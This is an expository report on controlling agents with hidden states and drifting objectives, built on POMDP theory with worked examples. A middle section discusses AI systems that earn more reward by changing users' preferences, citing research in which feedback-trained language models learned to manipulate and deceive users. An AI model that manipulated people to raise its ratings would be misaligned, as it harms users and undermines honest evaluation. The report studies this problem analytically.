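# Stochastic control of autonomous agents with hidden states and drifting objectives

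## What it means to control an agent whose state is hidden

Stochastic control is the study of how to choose actions for a system that changes partly at random. In many such problems, the decision-maker cannot observe the system's state directly. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) gives the example of a physician whose patient has complaints that fit several diseases. The physician can wait, order tests or operate. Meanwhile, the disease may get worse, and a wrong treatment may rule out the right one later. Robot navigation, target tracking and machine maintenance have the same structure.

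An autonomous agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a computer program that acts without instructions at every step, may also have a goal of its own. That goal can change, and the standard by which people judge the agent's behaviour can change too. Whoever controls the agent may therefore be unsure of both its current state and the current objective, with only imperfect signals about either.

### The parts of a control problem

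At each time step, the *controller*, which may be a person, an organisation or another program, chooses an *action*: it sends a correction, restarts the agent, or leaves it alone. Writers on planning in artificial intelligence usually call this decision-maker "the agent". Because the system being controlled here is also an agent, it is clearer to call the decision-maker the controller, as engineers do, and keep "agent" for the *controlled agent*.

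The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that, together with the actions, determines the probabilities of what happens next. Once the current state is known, earlier states cannot improve a forecast. This is called the Markov property, and the modeller can choose what to include in the state as long as the property holds. If the agent's goal affects what it does next, the goal belongs in the state along with position, speed and fuel. A changing standard for scoring the controller's performance belongs there too. A variable θ, the *objective parameter*, can represent whichever objective is in force.

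An *observation* is the partial or noisy signal the controller receives about the state. A *cost* is a number that depends on the state and the action at one step, and the controller aims to minimise the sum of the costs. Many papers, mostly in computer science, instead maximise rewards, which are equivalent to costs with the sign reversed.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the controller has seen so far to an action. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) contrasts open-loop control, where the controller settles every action at the start, with closed-loop control, where it waits for the latest information before each one. A policy is closed-loop. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) calls a policy admissible if each action depends only on the measurements up to that moment and the controller's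 own earlier actions. For example, "restart the agent as soon as its goal changes" is not an admissible policy if the controller can't see the goal change.

The *horizon* is the stretch of time over which costs count. With a finite horizon, the controller adds them up over a set number of steps. With an infinite horizon, the sum may have no limit, and there are two common remedies. One is to discount, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a run of ten steps on average. The other remedy is to minimise the average cost per step, which Bowyer notes makes sense when the total is infinite under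 every policy.

### The POMDP

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs, and the controller sees the state at every step. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, has the same components, but the controller receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. Kaelbling and colleagues write a POMDP as a six-part tuple, and one can add a starting distribution and a discount factor.

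A standard classroom example is a baby who may or may not be hungry. JuliaPOMDP's *Defining a POMDP*, a software guide, traces it to the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray. The numbers below come from the problem description *Crying Baby*, with rewards turned into costs. The starting distribution is only an illustration.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
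|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | hungry, sated |
| A | the possible actions | feed, sing, ignore |
| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | feeding always leaves the baby sated; otherwise a sated baby becomes hungry with probability 0.1 and a hungry one stays hungry |
| Ω | the possible observations | crying, quiet |
| O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o once action a has led to s′ | a hungry baby cries with probability 0.8, or 0.9 if the caregiver sings; a sated baby cries with probability 0.1, or never if the caregiver sings |
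| c(s, a) | cost of one step | 10 if the baby is hungry, plus 5 for feeding or 0.5 for singing |
| b₀ | probabilities of the starting states | sated with certainty |
| γ | discount factor | 0.9 |

Singing does no more for hunger than ignoring the baby does, but a sated baby never cries during a song, so a cry then proves hunger. Singing reduces the caregiver's reward by 0.5 in exchange for this better information. POMDPs have no separate category for such actions, and Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as a strength of the model, since in general every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. Whether the information is worth the lost reward depends on the rest of the problem. With the discount factor of 0.9 and no end date, the optimal caregiver never sings, whatever the evidence so far, while in some finite-horizon versions singing is optimal.

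### Why a belief takes the place of the state

If the controller saw the state, it could base each action on the state alone. When the state is hidden, the latest observation is not an adequate substitute, as the baby example shows. If the baby cries right after a feed, it is certainly sated, because feeding always works and contented babies also cry occasionally. If the caregiver has instead ignored an initially sated baby for ten steps, the probability that it has become hungry is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, before counting any of the crying as evidence, and a cry raises that probability further. Because the two cries are identical, a rule that uses only the latest observation has to treat them alike.

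Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building. If its rule for choosing actions uses only what it currently observes, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness in the rule helps a little by letting the robot break out of loops, but it needs memory to do well.

A controller could in principle remember everything, but the record gets longer at every step. The textbook section *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states that the size of a policy written as a function of the whole history grows exponentially with the length of that history. The controller therefore needs a summary. The single most probable state is too crude, because it leaves out how sure the controller is. For example, a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the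 fourth or the seventh floor should perhaps look for a sign on the wall first, but it cannot work that out if its summary contains only "fourth floor".

The summary that works is the *belief*, the probability distribution over hidden states given all observations and actions so far. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. Each time it tries to move east, it has a 0.9 probability of going east and a 0.1 probability of going west, but it stays in place if a wall at either end blocks it. After one try without seeing the goal, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Neither observation distinguishes between the three cells, but the robot is now probably in cell 4 because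 the belief also accounts for the moves it tried to make.

Hauskrecht credits Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) with showing that the belief can replace the full history in the standard model. According to Hauskrecht, any replacement must give the same probabilities as the full history for the current state and for the next observation after any action. The belief meets both conditions, so a controller that keeps its belief up to date can discard the history without loss. The *filter* is the procedure that updates the belief after each action and observation.

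The hidden-state problem becomes a visible one when the belief b is treated as the state, because the controller computes b and so always knows it. The cost of an action at belief b is the average of c(s, a) over the states, weighted by the probabilities in b, and the next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the new observation. This is an ordinary MDP, and *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) emphasises that solving it takes no new principle, since the backward reasoning for visible states carries over with b in place of s. The controller's work then has two parts, estimating and acting. An engineer can design the two separately without loss only in certain systems, a result called the separation principle.

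A belief about the present state alone is not enough when observations arrive late or actions take effect late, as Hauskrecht notes, and the modeller must then add the pending signals and commands to the state. A controller that sees its costs as they arise must count them among its observations because they can carry information about the hidden state, as *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* points out. A caregiver who was charged 10 after every hungry step would not need to listen for crying. The drawback of the reduction is that it replaces a finite set of n states with a continuous space of beliefs with n − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment when there are two states. Yüksel (2023), in *Another Look at Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, instead treats the history itself as the state, and gives conditions under which a controller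 that remembers only a recent window of it does almost as well as one with full memory.

The model grew out of factory inspection as much as control theory. Girshick and Rubin (1952), in *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*, studied a production process with two working states and two states of repair. Breiman (1962), in *A Model for Quality Control*, asked when to stop a machine whose condition can be judged only from the items it produces, three years before Åström published his paper. Operations researchers then developed methods for computing solutions. Smallwood and Sondik, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), gave an exact algorithm for any finite horizon, with machine maintenance as their example. Sondik extended the work to discounted costs with no end date in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes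 over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). Two decades later, Kaelbling and colleagues summarized these results for researchers in artificial intelligence.

### Kinds of guarantee

Papers on control often end in a theorem about how well some policy performs, and these theorems guarantee quite different things. Let J(π) be the expected cost of policy π over the chosen horizon, and J* the lowest expected cost that any admissible policy can reach.

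*Exact optimality* means J(π) = J*, so no other policy that receives the same poor signals does better. A controller who could see the state might do far better, so an optimal policy can still perform poorly.

A *bounded loss* means J(π) ≤ J* + ε for some stated ε. Such bounds often come from the computation that produces the policy. In value iteration, a standard method, the planner works out the best achievable result for one step, then for two, and so on, until another step makes almost no difference. For MDPs, Kaelbling and colleagues cite the result that if the last round changed no value by more than δ, the policy based on it falls short of the optimum by at most 2δγ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.18 when γ = 0.9 but 1.98 when γ = 0.99, so the same tolerance gives a much weaker guarantee when the future counts for more. Hauskrecht states a bound of the same form for values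 computed over beliefs.

A *regret bound* is an upper limit on how much more loss a controller accumulates over a run than a stated comparison policy would have. A controller with low regret can still perform badly if the comparison policy is bad.

A *bound on the probability of harm* guarantees that the chance of a given harmful event within T steps is at most p. The other guarantees don't provide this directly, because they concern totals or averages. A policy that costs 1 on every run has the same expected cost as one that costs 100 on one run in a hundred and 0 on the rest, but someone who fears the high-cost run would prefer the first. An expected cost does give a crude limit. If costs are never negative and average at most m per run, the probability that a run costs k or more is at most m/k. This limit is usually too loose to be useful for rare disasters.

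### Two running examples

The *two-mode agent* is either on-goal or off-goal, and it starts on-goal. Each step goes as follows.

1. If the agent is on-goal, it slips off-goal with probability 0.02. If it is already off-goal, it stays there.
2. A monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.1 when the agent is on-goal and 0.6 when it is off-goal.
3. The controller either lets the agent run or resets it.
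4. If the agent runs, the step costs 1 when it is off-goal and nothing when it is on-goal. A reset costs 0.5 and puts the agent back on-goal in time to avoid the off-goal charge for that step.

The controller sees the alarms but not the off-goal charges, which would reveal the mode. The agent resembles Breiman's machine, which also has a good and a bad condition, never recovers without repair, and reveals its condition only through a higher rate of defective items, though repairing the machine also takes time. The model differs slightly from the baby example, where hunger still incurs a charge of 10 on the step when the caregiver feeds the baby. Resets don't prevent slips, so whatever the controller does, the agent slips at least once in 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. A useful bound on harm therefore has to concern the time the agent spends off-goal.

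The *tracking agent* has a position x on a line and should stay close to a target θ, which wanders:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)

Here u(t) is the controller's action, a push in either direction, and w(t) and v(t) are random disturbances, each with variance 0.5. The controller sees neither x nor θ. It gets a measurement of the gap e(t) = x(t) − θ(t), with an error of variance 1. Each step costs e(t)² + u(t)², so being far from the target is expensive and so is pushing hard. All the noises are Gaussian with mean zero and independent of one another. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

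e(t+1) = e(t) + u(t) + w(t) − v(t)

The gap alone can therefore serve as the state, with a combined disturbance of variance 1. Because the gap can take any real value, its probabilities can't be listed in tables, so equations take the place of T and O. Kara and Yüksel set up the general problem in this form, with one equation for how the state moves and one for how the measurement depends on the state.

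In the two-mode example, the agent's goal drifts while the controller's standard stays fixed. In the tracking example, the controller's standard changes. Neither example has a natural last step, and the disturbances never stop, so the total cost of an endless run is infinite under every policy. Comparing policies over such a run requires using the average cost per step or a discount factor.

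## Deciding whose objective drifts and which one counts

An agent's behaviour can stop matching what people want because the agent has begun to pursue something else or because people have changed their minds. The modeller has to decide which of these changes the objective parameter θ describes, because the controller should hold the agent to the existing standard if the agent's goal has drifted, but bring it to the new standard if people have changed their minds.

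### Where θ enters the model

From here on, let x stand for everything in the state except θ, so the full hidden state is (x, θ). A prime marks a value at the next step, P gives the probabilities of x′, and Q gives those of θ′.

With a *drifting standard*, the objective by which people judge the controller changes, so θ appears in the cost:

P(x′ | x, a), Q(θ′ | θ), c(x, θ, a)

With a *drifting agent goal*, the controlled agent's own goal changes while the standard stays fixed. θ then appears in the dynamics, through the agent's behaviour, and drops out of the cost:

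P(x′ | x, θ, a), Q(θ′ | θ, a), c(x, a)

Here Q depends on the action as well, because a controller can often repair an agent's goal, for example with a reset.

In the tracking example, θ enters through the cost, (x − θ)² + u². In the two-mode example, θ enters through the agent's behaviour and the cost function is fixed, though this is hard to see in the short description, where every off-goal step costs 1. In the full model, x records whether the agent does damage on a step, the cost is a charge for damage, and an off-goal agent does damage more often. The 1 is an average cost per off-goal step, as when damage costs 2 and occurs on half of those steps.

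Turning the tracking example round shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that θ is now the agent's own target, that the agent closes half the distance to it at every step, and that the controller wants the agent to stay at 0:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(θ(t) − x(t)) + u(t) + w(t), with cost x(t)² + u(t)²

If there is no noise and θ settles at 4, the controller in the original version pushes the agent to 4 and then incurs no further cost. In the reversed version, it has to push against the agent throughout the run. The cost is lowest when it holds the agent at x = 0.8, which takes a constant push of −1.6 and gives a cost of 0.8² + 1.6² = 3.2 per step. If the controller stops pushing, the agent moves to 4 and the cost rises to 16 per step. An action that repaired θ would be valuable in the reversed version, but in the original version, changing θ would change the standard itself.

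Both can drift at once, in which case the state needs two objective parameters, one for the agent and one for the standard.

*Dynamic Programming for POMDP with Jointly Discrete and Continuous State-Spaces*, by Lee, He and Hu, studies a model with the same form as the drifting agent goal. The controller measures a continuous state x but cannot see a discrete mode, such as the state of mind of the people in a building whose climate it regulates. The mode affects how x moves, while the reward depends only on x and the action. The paper combines x and the mode into a single state with a known Markov law, and the controller acts on x and a belief about the mode. It updates this belief using only the mode's transition probabilities, whereas a full filter would also use what each new x reveals about the mode.

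They also ask how much a controller loses if it remembers only a recent window of x instead of the belief. With rewards between 0 and M and n modes, the long-run error in the computed values is at most Mγn²l/(1 − γ)², where l measures how strongly a belief from before the window still affects the present one. For two modes, M = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 360 times l. Since no value can then exceed 10, the bound is informative only if l is below 1/36. If the mode drifts as slowly as in the two-mode agent without resets, each extra remembered step reduces l by only 2%, so the window has to hold 178 values before the bound is informative.

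### When θ follows a known random law

Once the modeller knows P and Q, both cases are ordinary POMDPs. The pair s = (x, θ) is the state, and its transition probabilities are products:

- drifting standard: T(s, a, s′) = P(x′ | x, a) · Q(θ′ | θ)
- drifting agent goal: T(s, a, s′) = P(x′ | x, θ, a) · Q(θ′ | θ, a)

Each product depends only on the present pair and the action, so the Markov property holds. The cost is a function of the same pair and action, whether or not it depends on θ. The belief becomes a joint distribution over pairs, and the controller can plan with it as before, but the belief space is larger. With ten values of x and five of θ, there are 50 pairs, so the belief space has 49 dimensions instead of nine. An unknown but constant objective is the special case in which Q leaves θ unchanged.

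The difficulty then moves to specifying Q and c. Specifying Q mostly means answering factual questions, such as how fast θ moves and whether it wanders freely or tends to return to a usual value. Modellers usually impose this law from outside the agent. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) criticises an earlier method on these grounds, one that joins states and preferences into a single augmented state. It proposes an agent that generates its own priorities, with an outer network that sets them and an inner policy that carries them out. The Q of such an agent results from its training, so a modeller trying to control it would have to estimate Q from the agent's behaviour.

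*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* proposes designing the law of drift itself. Its author argues that a general artificial intelligence would quite probably have aims that change during its lifetime, so the designer's task would be to write a rule that guides those aims to an equilibrium in which the agent behaves well by human values. In this report's notation, the designer would choose Q, whereas most alignment research tries to choose a fixed θ.

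Data on the drift cannot settle which standard the cost should use. The cost c(x, θ, a) scores each step by the standard in force at that step, but one could instead score the whole run by the initial standard. After 100 steps, the tracking agent's target has typically moved about seven units from its starting point. The controller should follow the target there if the current standard counts, but should stay at the starting point if the initial one does. In this example, at least, the controller cannot improve its score by moving the target, because Q does not depend on its actions.

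### When actions can change the standard

The actions of a recommender system or a chatbot can change what its users want. Here the AI system is the controller, and the user supplies the standard for judging its actions.

Suppose an assistant serves one person for ten steps. Serving the person's present preference earns 1 per step. The assistant can instead spend the first step changing the preference, which earns 0. The next nine steps then earn 2 each when judged by the new preference, but 0 when judged by the old one.

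| Policy | Total by the preference in force at each step | Total by the original preference |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the present preference | 10 | 10 |
| Change the preference first | 18 | 0 |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) for problems of this kind. It has five parts: a set S of states, a set Θ of possible values of θ, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each θ. The paper defines θ broadly as the person's cognitive state, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates an action. Under T, a single action can change both the world and the person.

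In a DR-MDP, any R_θ can score any step, even one that occurred under a different θ. The model can therefore represent, for example, how strongly a person now objects to a future in which they are happy to have been manipulated. A model whose only cost depends on the θ in effect at each step cannot represent that judgement.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every θ that the system could bring about. In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. The best policy is never to expose him under his natural θ, but always to expose him under his influenced θ. To get a single optimum, a designer has to add a utility function U(ξ), which assigns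 a number to each whole trajectory ξ of states, preferences and actions.

The choice of U determines what incentives the system has to influence the person. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the person if θ evolves with different probabilities than under a policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate steering. It also requires specifying what "doing nothing" means, which is hard for a recommender system that always has to show something.

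If U adds up rewards, each measured by the θ in force at that step, a system that maximises it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in any run of three steps or more, because doing so loses 100 once and gains 100 on every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two values of θ, no randomness and no way back after the change. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the change in a long enough run. The ten-step example meets this condition, with averages of 2 and 1. Over H steps, changing the preference earns 2(H − 1) and leaving it alone earns H, so the policies tie at two steps and changing it earns more in any longer run.

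Keeping the system short-sighted removes only some of the incentives. A recommender that looks one step ahead still has an incentive to show clickbait, which raises engagement now but disillusions users later. A longer horizon would account for that loss. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a recommender picks each video by its predicted effect on session length, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this procedure converges to the policy a long-horizon planner would find.

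### Eight ways to score a changing preference

Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of objective. The table applies each to the ten-step example, under three added assumptions: the preference would not change by itself, serving it counts as doing nothing, and the new preference gives 0 for being served in the old way.

| Objective | What scores each step | Ten-step choice | Main weakness |
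|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the θ in force at that step | change | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the θ in force at the end | change | ignores all earlier views |
| Initial reward | the θ in force at the start | serve | can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | the θ that would have arisen without the system | serve | gives up on improving the natural course, and can still reward influence |
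| Constrained real-time reward | the θ in force, with θ required to evolve as it would without the system | serve | often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | the θ in force, looking one step ahead | serve | less capable, and still open to clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one θ that the designer selects | depends on the selection | someone has to select it |
| ParetoUD | every reachable θ, each of which must give at least the total for inaction | serve | often leaves only inaction |

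Final reward allows the most influence. In Bob's case, it favours exposure even in a run of a single step, because the system is judged only by the preferences Bob has after exposure. Under initial reward, the system gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can still be rewarded for changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, although it would not make him happy. His initial preference favours encouraging him, so the system keeps doing so even after he becomes a poet, dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone.

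The two cautious objectives can instead be too restrictive. Constrained real-time reward rules out every policy that alters the course of θ, which leaves only inaction in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. They propose ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable), which permits influence only if it is an improvement under every θ. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that no other policy can beat under one θ without doing worse under another. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying undecided is the worst outcome as judged by the undecided Taylor, the cook or the teacher, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case and the ten-step example, the values of θ conflict too much, so ParetoUD leaves the person alone.

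Only real-time and final reward clearly favour changing the preference in the ten-step example, and Carroll and colleagues argue that both resemble common practice. Recommender systems trained by trial and error add up clicks and other engagement as they occur, which is close to real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. People judge each answer after reading it, which resembles final reward if each word counts as a step and myopic reward if each answer does. These parallels rest on strong simplifications, for example that the system can infer the person's θ from its data and that different people in the same condition change in the same way.

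Some experimental evidence supports the worry. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations in which language models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users to get positive ratings, and standard evaluations may miss this behaviour. The users were simulated, so the experiments don't show how often such training would produce manipulation with real people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) makes influence the stated aim and studies how to bring people's preferences closer to the mathematical models that RLHF assumes. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that AI systems could also shift a society's preferences by changing enough individuals or by affecting who belongs to the population.

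### Why control theory cannot choose the score

In control theory, the cost function is given and the task is to find the policy that minimises it. Both scores in the ten-step example define proper control problems. Scoring by the preference in force requires including the current θ in the state, and scoring by the original preference requires including θ(0) as well. Carroll and colleagues prove that any U can be handled similarly, because adding the whole history to the state and giving U as the reward at the end produces an ordinary MDP. Each of these problems has its own optimal policy, and the same theorems apply to all of them.

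Knowing more about the person would not settle the choice of score either. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how θ changes, and the disagreement remains. In practice, θ is hidden and sometimes leaves no signal in the observations, which adds a separate estimation problem.

Two examples from the same paper show that mathematics alone cannot provide the answer. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired or leave her on the couch. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the nudges even when she is tired. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are identical to those in Bob's case, so any rule that uses only these must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. One could object that the numbers omit something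 relevant, such as how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in the form of rewards.

The case for scoring each step by the preference in force at the time is that the step affects the person as they are then. People also change their minds for good reasons. In another example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order her some. If the assistant refuses, it overrules a competent adult on behalf of an earlier self she no longer agrees with. In the ten-step example, the person is better served, by their own standards at the time, for nine of the ten steps.

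Comparing policies by totals such as 18 assumes that the numbers from two different preferences are comparable. Halving the new preference's scale would not change which policies are best by that preference, but the nine steps would then earn 9, and serving the old preference would win by 10 to 9. Some writers accept such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves, while others reject them. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the sum favors influence even though inaction is better by 5 under both values of θ. Under one θ, inaction earns 5 and influence earns 0. Under the other, inaction earns 25 and influence earns 20. Influence brings the person to the θ with the higher numbers, so over ten steps from the lower θ, constant inaction totals 50, while influencing the person on every step but the last totals 185.

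The argument for using the original preference is that the system did not influence it, at least if someone recorded it before the system began to act. The assistant that changes the preference delivers nothing the person first wanted, and it created the new preference that favors the change. If the new preference counts, a system can justify almost any influence that succeeds in changing what a person wants.

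However, the original preference may not deserve so much weight. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preference would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The starting point is also partly arbitrary. In the ten-step example, if someone first recorded the preference after it changed, the new preference would count as the original. Retraining the system on fresh feedback has the same weakness, because a person whose preference the system has already changed may confirm the new one.

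Compromises also need a judgement from outside the theory. Carroll and colleagues discuss the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to take a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves, but the theory doesn't determine the weights. Under the assumptions of the table above, changing the preference is worth 0 by the old preference and 18 by the new one, while serving the old preference is worth 10 by the old and 0 by the new. The change therefore has the higher average if the new preference has a weight above 10/28, or about 36%.

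Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict a system to clear improvements and risk that it does almost nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting that wrong. The paper's examples are small and invented, but they are enough to show that each of the eight objectives can fail. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

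### Limiting the influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the second option and try to limit influence. Their model includes the world and the person's preferences and beliefs, all of which an AI system's actions can affect. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they treat the preferences and beliefs as hidden. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes its test. This objection is slightly overstated, since ParetoUD discards inaction when another policy beats it, as in Taylor's case. But Carroll and colleagues agree that such policies may be rare.

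Kanwal and Tran propose constraints, rather than a single correct score, for a system that pursues an estimate of the person's well-being. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. This would protect the unhappy poet but would not stop the assistant in the ten-step example, because the person looking back has the new preference and nothing to complain about.

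*Bounded influence* measures how far the person's expected preferences lie from where they would be under a baseline policy, and caps this distance both at each step and in total over the run. Suppose the old and new preferences are a distance of 1 apart and the baseline policy serves the old one. Changing the preference in the first step then produces a total distance of 9. A cap of 4 on the total rules that out, but a system that scores by the preference in force at each step can still wait until step 6 to make the change. It scores 5 before the change, 0 during it and 8 afterwards, for a total of 13, compared with 10 for leaving the preference alone. A cap below 1 on each step would prevent the change altogether, and would also prevent Diana's trainer from making a change of that size. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and both caps open, and acknowledge that the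 target remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

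## Choosing and testing a model of the drift

A controller that plans over the joint state (x, θ) needs Q, the law by which θ moves. The three standard choices for Q are a random walk, a process that keeps returning to a usual value, and a process that stays constant except for occasional jumps. They can look almost identical over a few steps, but they behave very differently in the long run.

### Three laws of drift

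In a *random walk*, every step adds a new disturbance to the present value:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)

If the disturbances are independent with mean zero and variance σ², their variances add, so after t steps θ has variance σ²t around its starting point, which grows without limit. The target in the tracking example drifts this way with σ² = 0.5.

A *mean-reverting* process has a usual value μ that pulls θ back:

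θ(t+1) = μ + φ(θ(t) − μ) + v(t), with φ between 0 and 1

The distance from μ shrinks by the factor φ at each step before the new disturbance is added. The variance V therefore follows V(t+1) = φ²V(t) + σ², which settles at σ²/(1 − φ²). With φ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.5, the limit is 2.63, so θ is usually within two or three units of μ. Setting φ = 1 gives the random walk again.

The continuous-time version is the *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, dθ = κ(μ − θ)dt + σdW, where κ is the speed of return to μ and W is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with very small and very frequent steps. Its long-run distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²/(2κ). Sampling the process once per unit of time gives the discrete version, with φ = e^(−κ).

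In a *jump* process, θ takes one of a few values, called modes, and has a fixed probability of moving from each mode to each other mode at every step. Choi, Yeung and Zhang used this process in a 1999 control model, the *hidden-mode MDP*. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), each mode is an ordinary MDP, one mode is active at a time, and the controller can only infer which one from past observations. The modes share states and actions but have different transition probabilities and rewards, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020). One application is elevator control, where conditions change over the day or week.

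*Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) points out that every hidden-mode MDP has an equivalent POMDP. But the hidden-mode MDP has fewer parameters to specify. With three modes, four states and two actions, it needs 96 transition probabilities within the modes and nine between them, while a general POMDP over the same 12 mode-state pairs needs 288.

The long-run behaviour of a jump process depends on whether it can return to a mode it has left. Suppose that at each step an on-goal agent slips off-goal with probability p, and an off-goal agent recovers with probability r. The probability that the agent is off-goal tends to p/(p + r), and the difference from this limit is multiplied by 1 − p − r at each step. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.08, the limit is 20% and the multiplier is 0.9. For the two-mode agent without resets, r = 0 and the limit is 100%.

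Hidden-mode MDPs have some restrictive assumptions. The modeller must fix the number of modes at the start, and the model suits only environments with few modes and infrequent changes. It also assumes that a mode that has lasted 100 steps is no more likely to end than a new one. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* covers a variant that removes this last restriction by drawing the length of each stay from a distribution the modeller chooses. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) notes that most methods in this family assume that past actions do not influence the changes. The two-mode agent violates that assumption because a reset changes the mode.

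### What data can tell the models apart

One way to tell a random walk from a mean-reverting process is to test whether the expected change in θ depends on its current level. The expected change is zero at every level for a random walk and −(1 − φ)(θ − μ) for a mean-reverting process, so under mean reversion a plot of changes against levels slopes downward and crosses zero at μ.

This test does not distinguish mean reversion from jumps. Suppose θ is 0 in the on-goal mode and 1 in the off-goal mode, with p = 0.02 and r = 0.08 as before. The expected change in θ is then 0.02 from the on-goal mode and −0.08 from the off-goal mode. A line through these two points has slope −0.1, the same as for a mean-reverting process with φ = 0.9. It crosses zero at θ = 0.2, a value that θ never takes.

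Changes over longer gaps give more information. The table compares a random walk with σ² = 0.5, a mean-reverting process with the same σ² and φ = 0.9, and a process that jumps between 0 and 4 with the probabilities above.

| | Random walk | Mean-reverting | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the change over 1 step | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Over 10 steps | 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Over 100 steps | 50 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
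| What a single step looks like | a small change every time | a small change every time | no change on 96.8% of steps, otherwise a change of 4 |

A modeller can identify the random walk from the 100-step gap and the jumps from the shape of the single steps. With only 20 steps of data, the modeller would find it hard to tell any of the models apart by variance.

Since θ is hidden, the modeller usually has only noisy measurements of it. Measurement error with variance 1 adds 2 to every variance in the table, which dominates the one-step row but hardly affects the comparison at 100 steps. Noise also distorts the test of slope. A measurement that happens to be too high tends to be followed by a lower one, so even a random walk appears to return to a usual level.

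Short records cause the same illusion even without measurement error. With three successive values of a random walk, we can plot each of the two changes against the value before it and draw a line through the two points. The line's slope is the second change divided by the first, minus 1. That ratio is as likely to be positive as negative, so the median slope is −1, although nothing pulls θ back. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer but is still considerable with eight values.

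A wrong model eventually shows up in the forecast errors. If the model is right, each error divided by its predicted standard deviation should have variance 1, and the one-step errors should show no pattern over time. Suppose the tracking target has wandered to 7, but the controller's model assumes that it reverts to 0 with φ = 0.9. The controller then forecasts 2.4 for ten steps later, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The true expected value is still 7, so the forecast is too low by about three predicted standard deviations on average, and later forecasts miss in the same direction for as long as the target stays far from 0.

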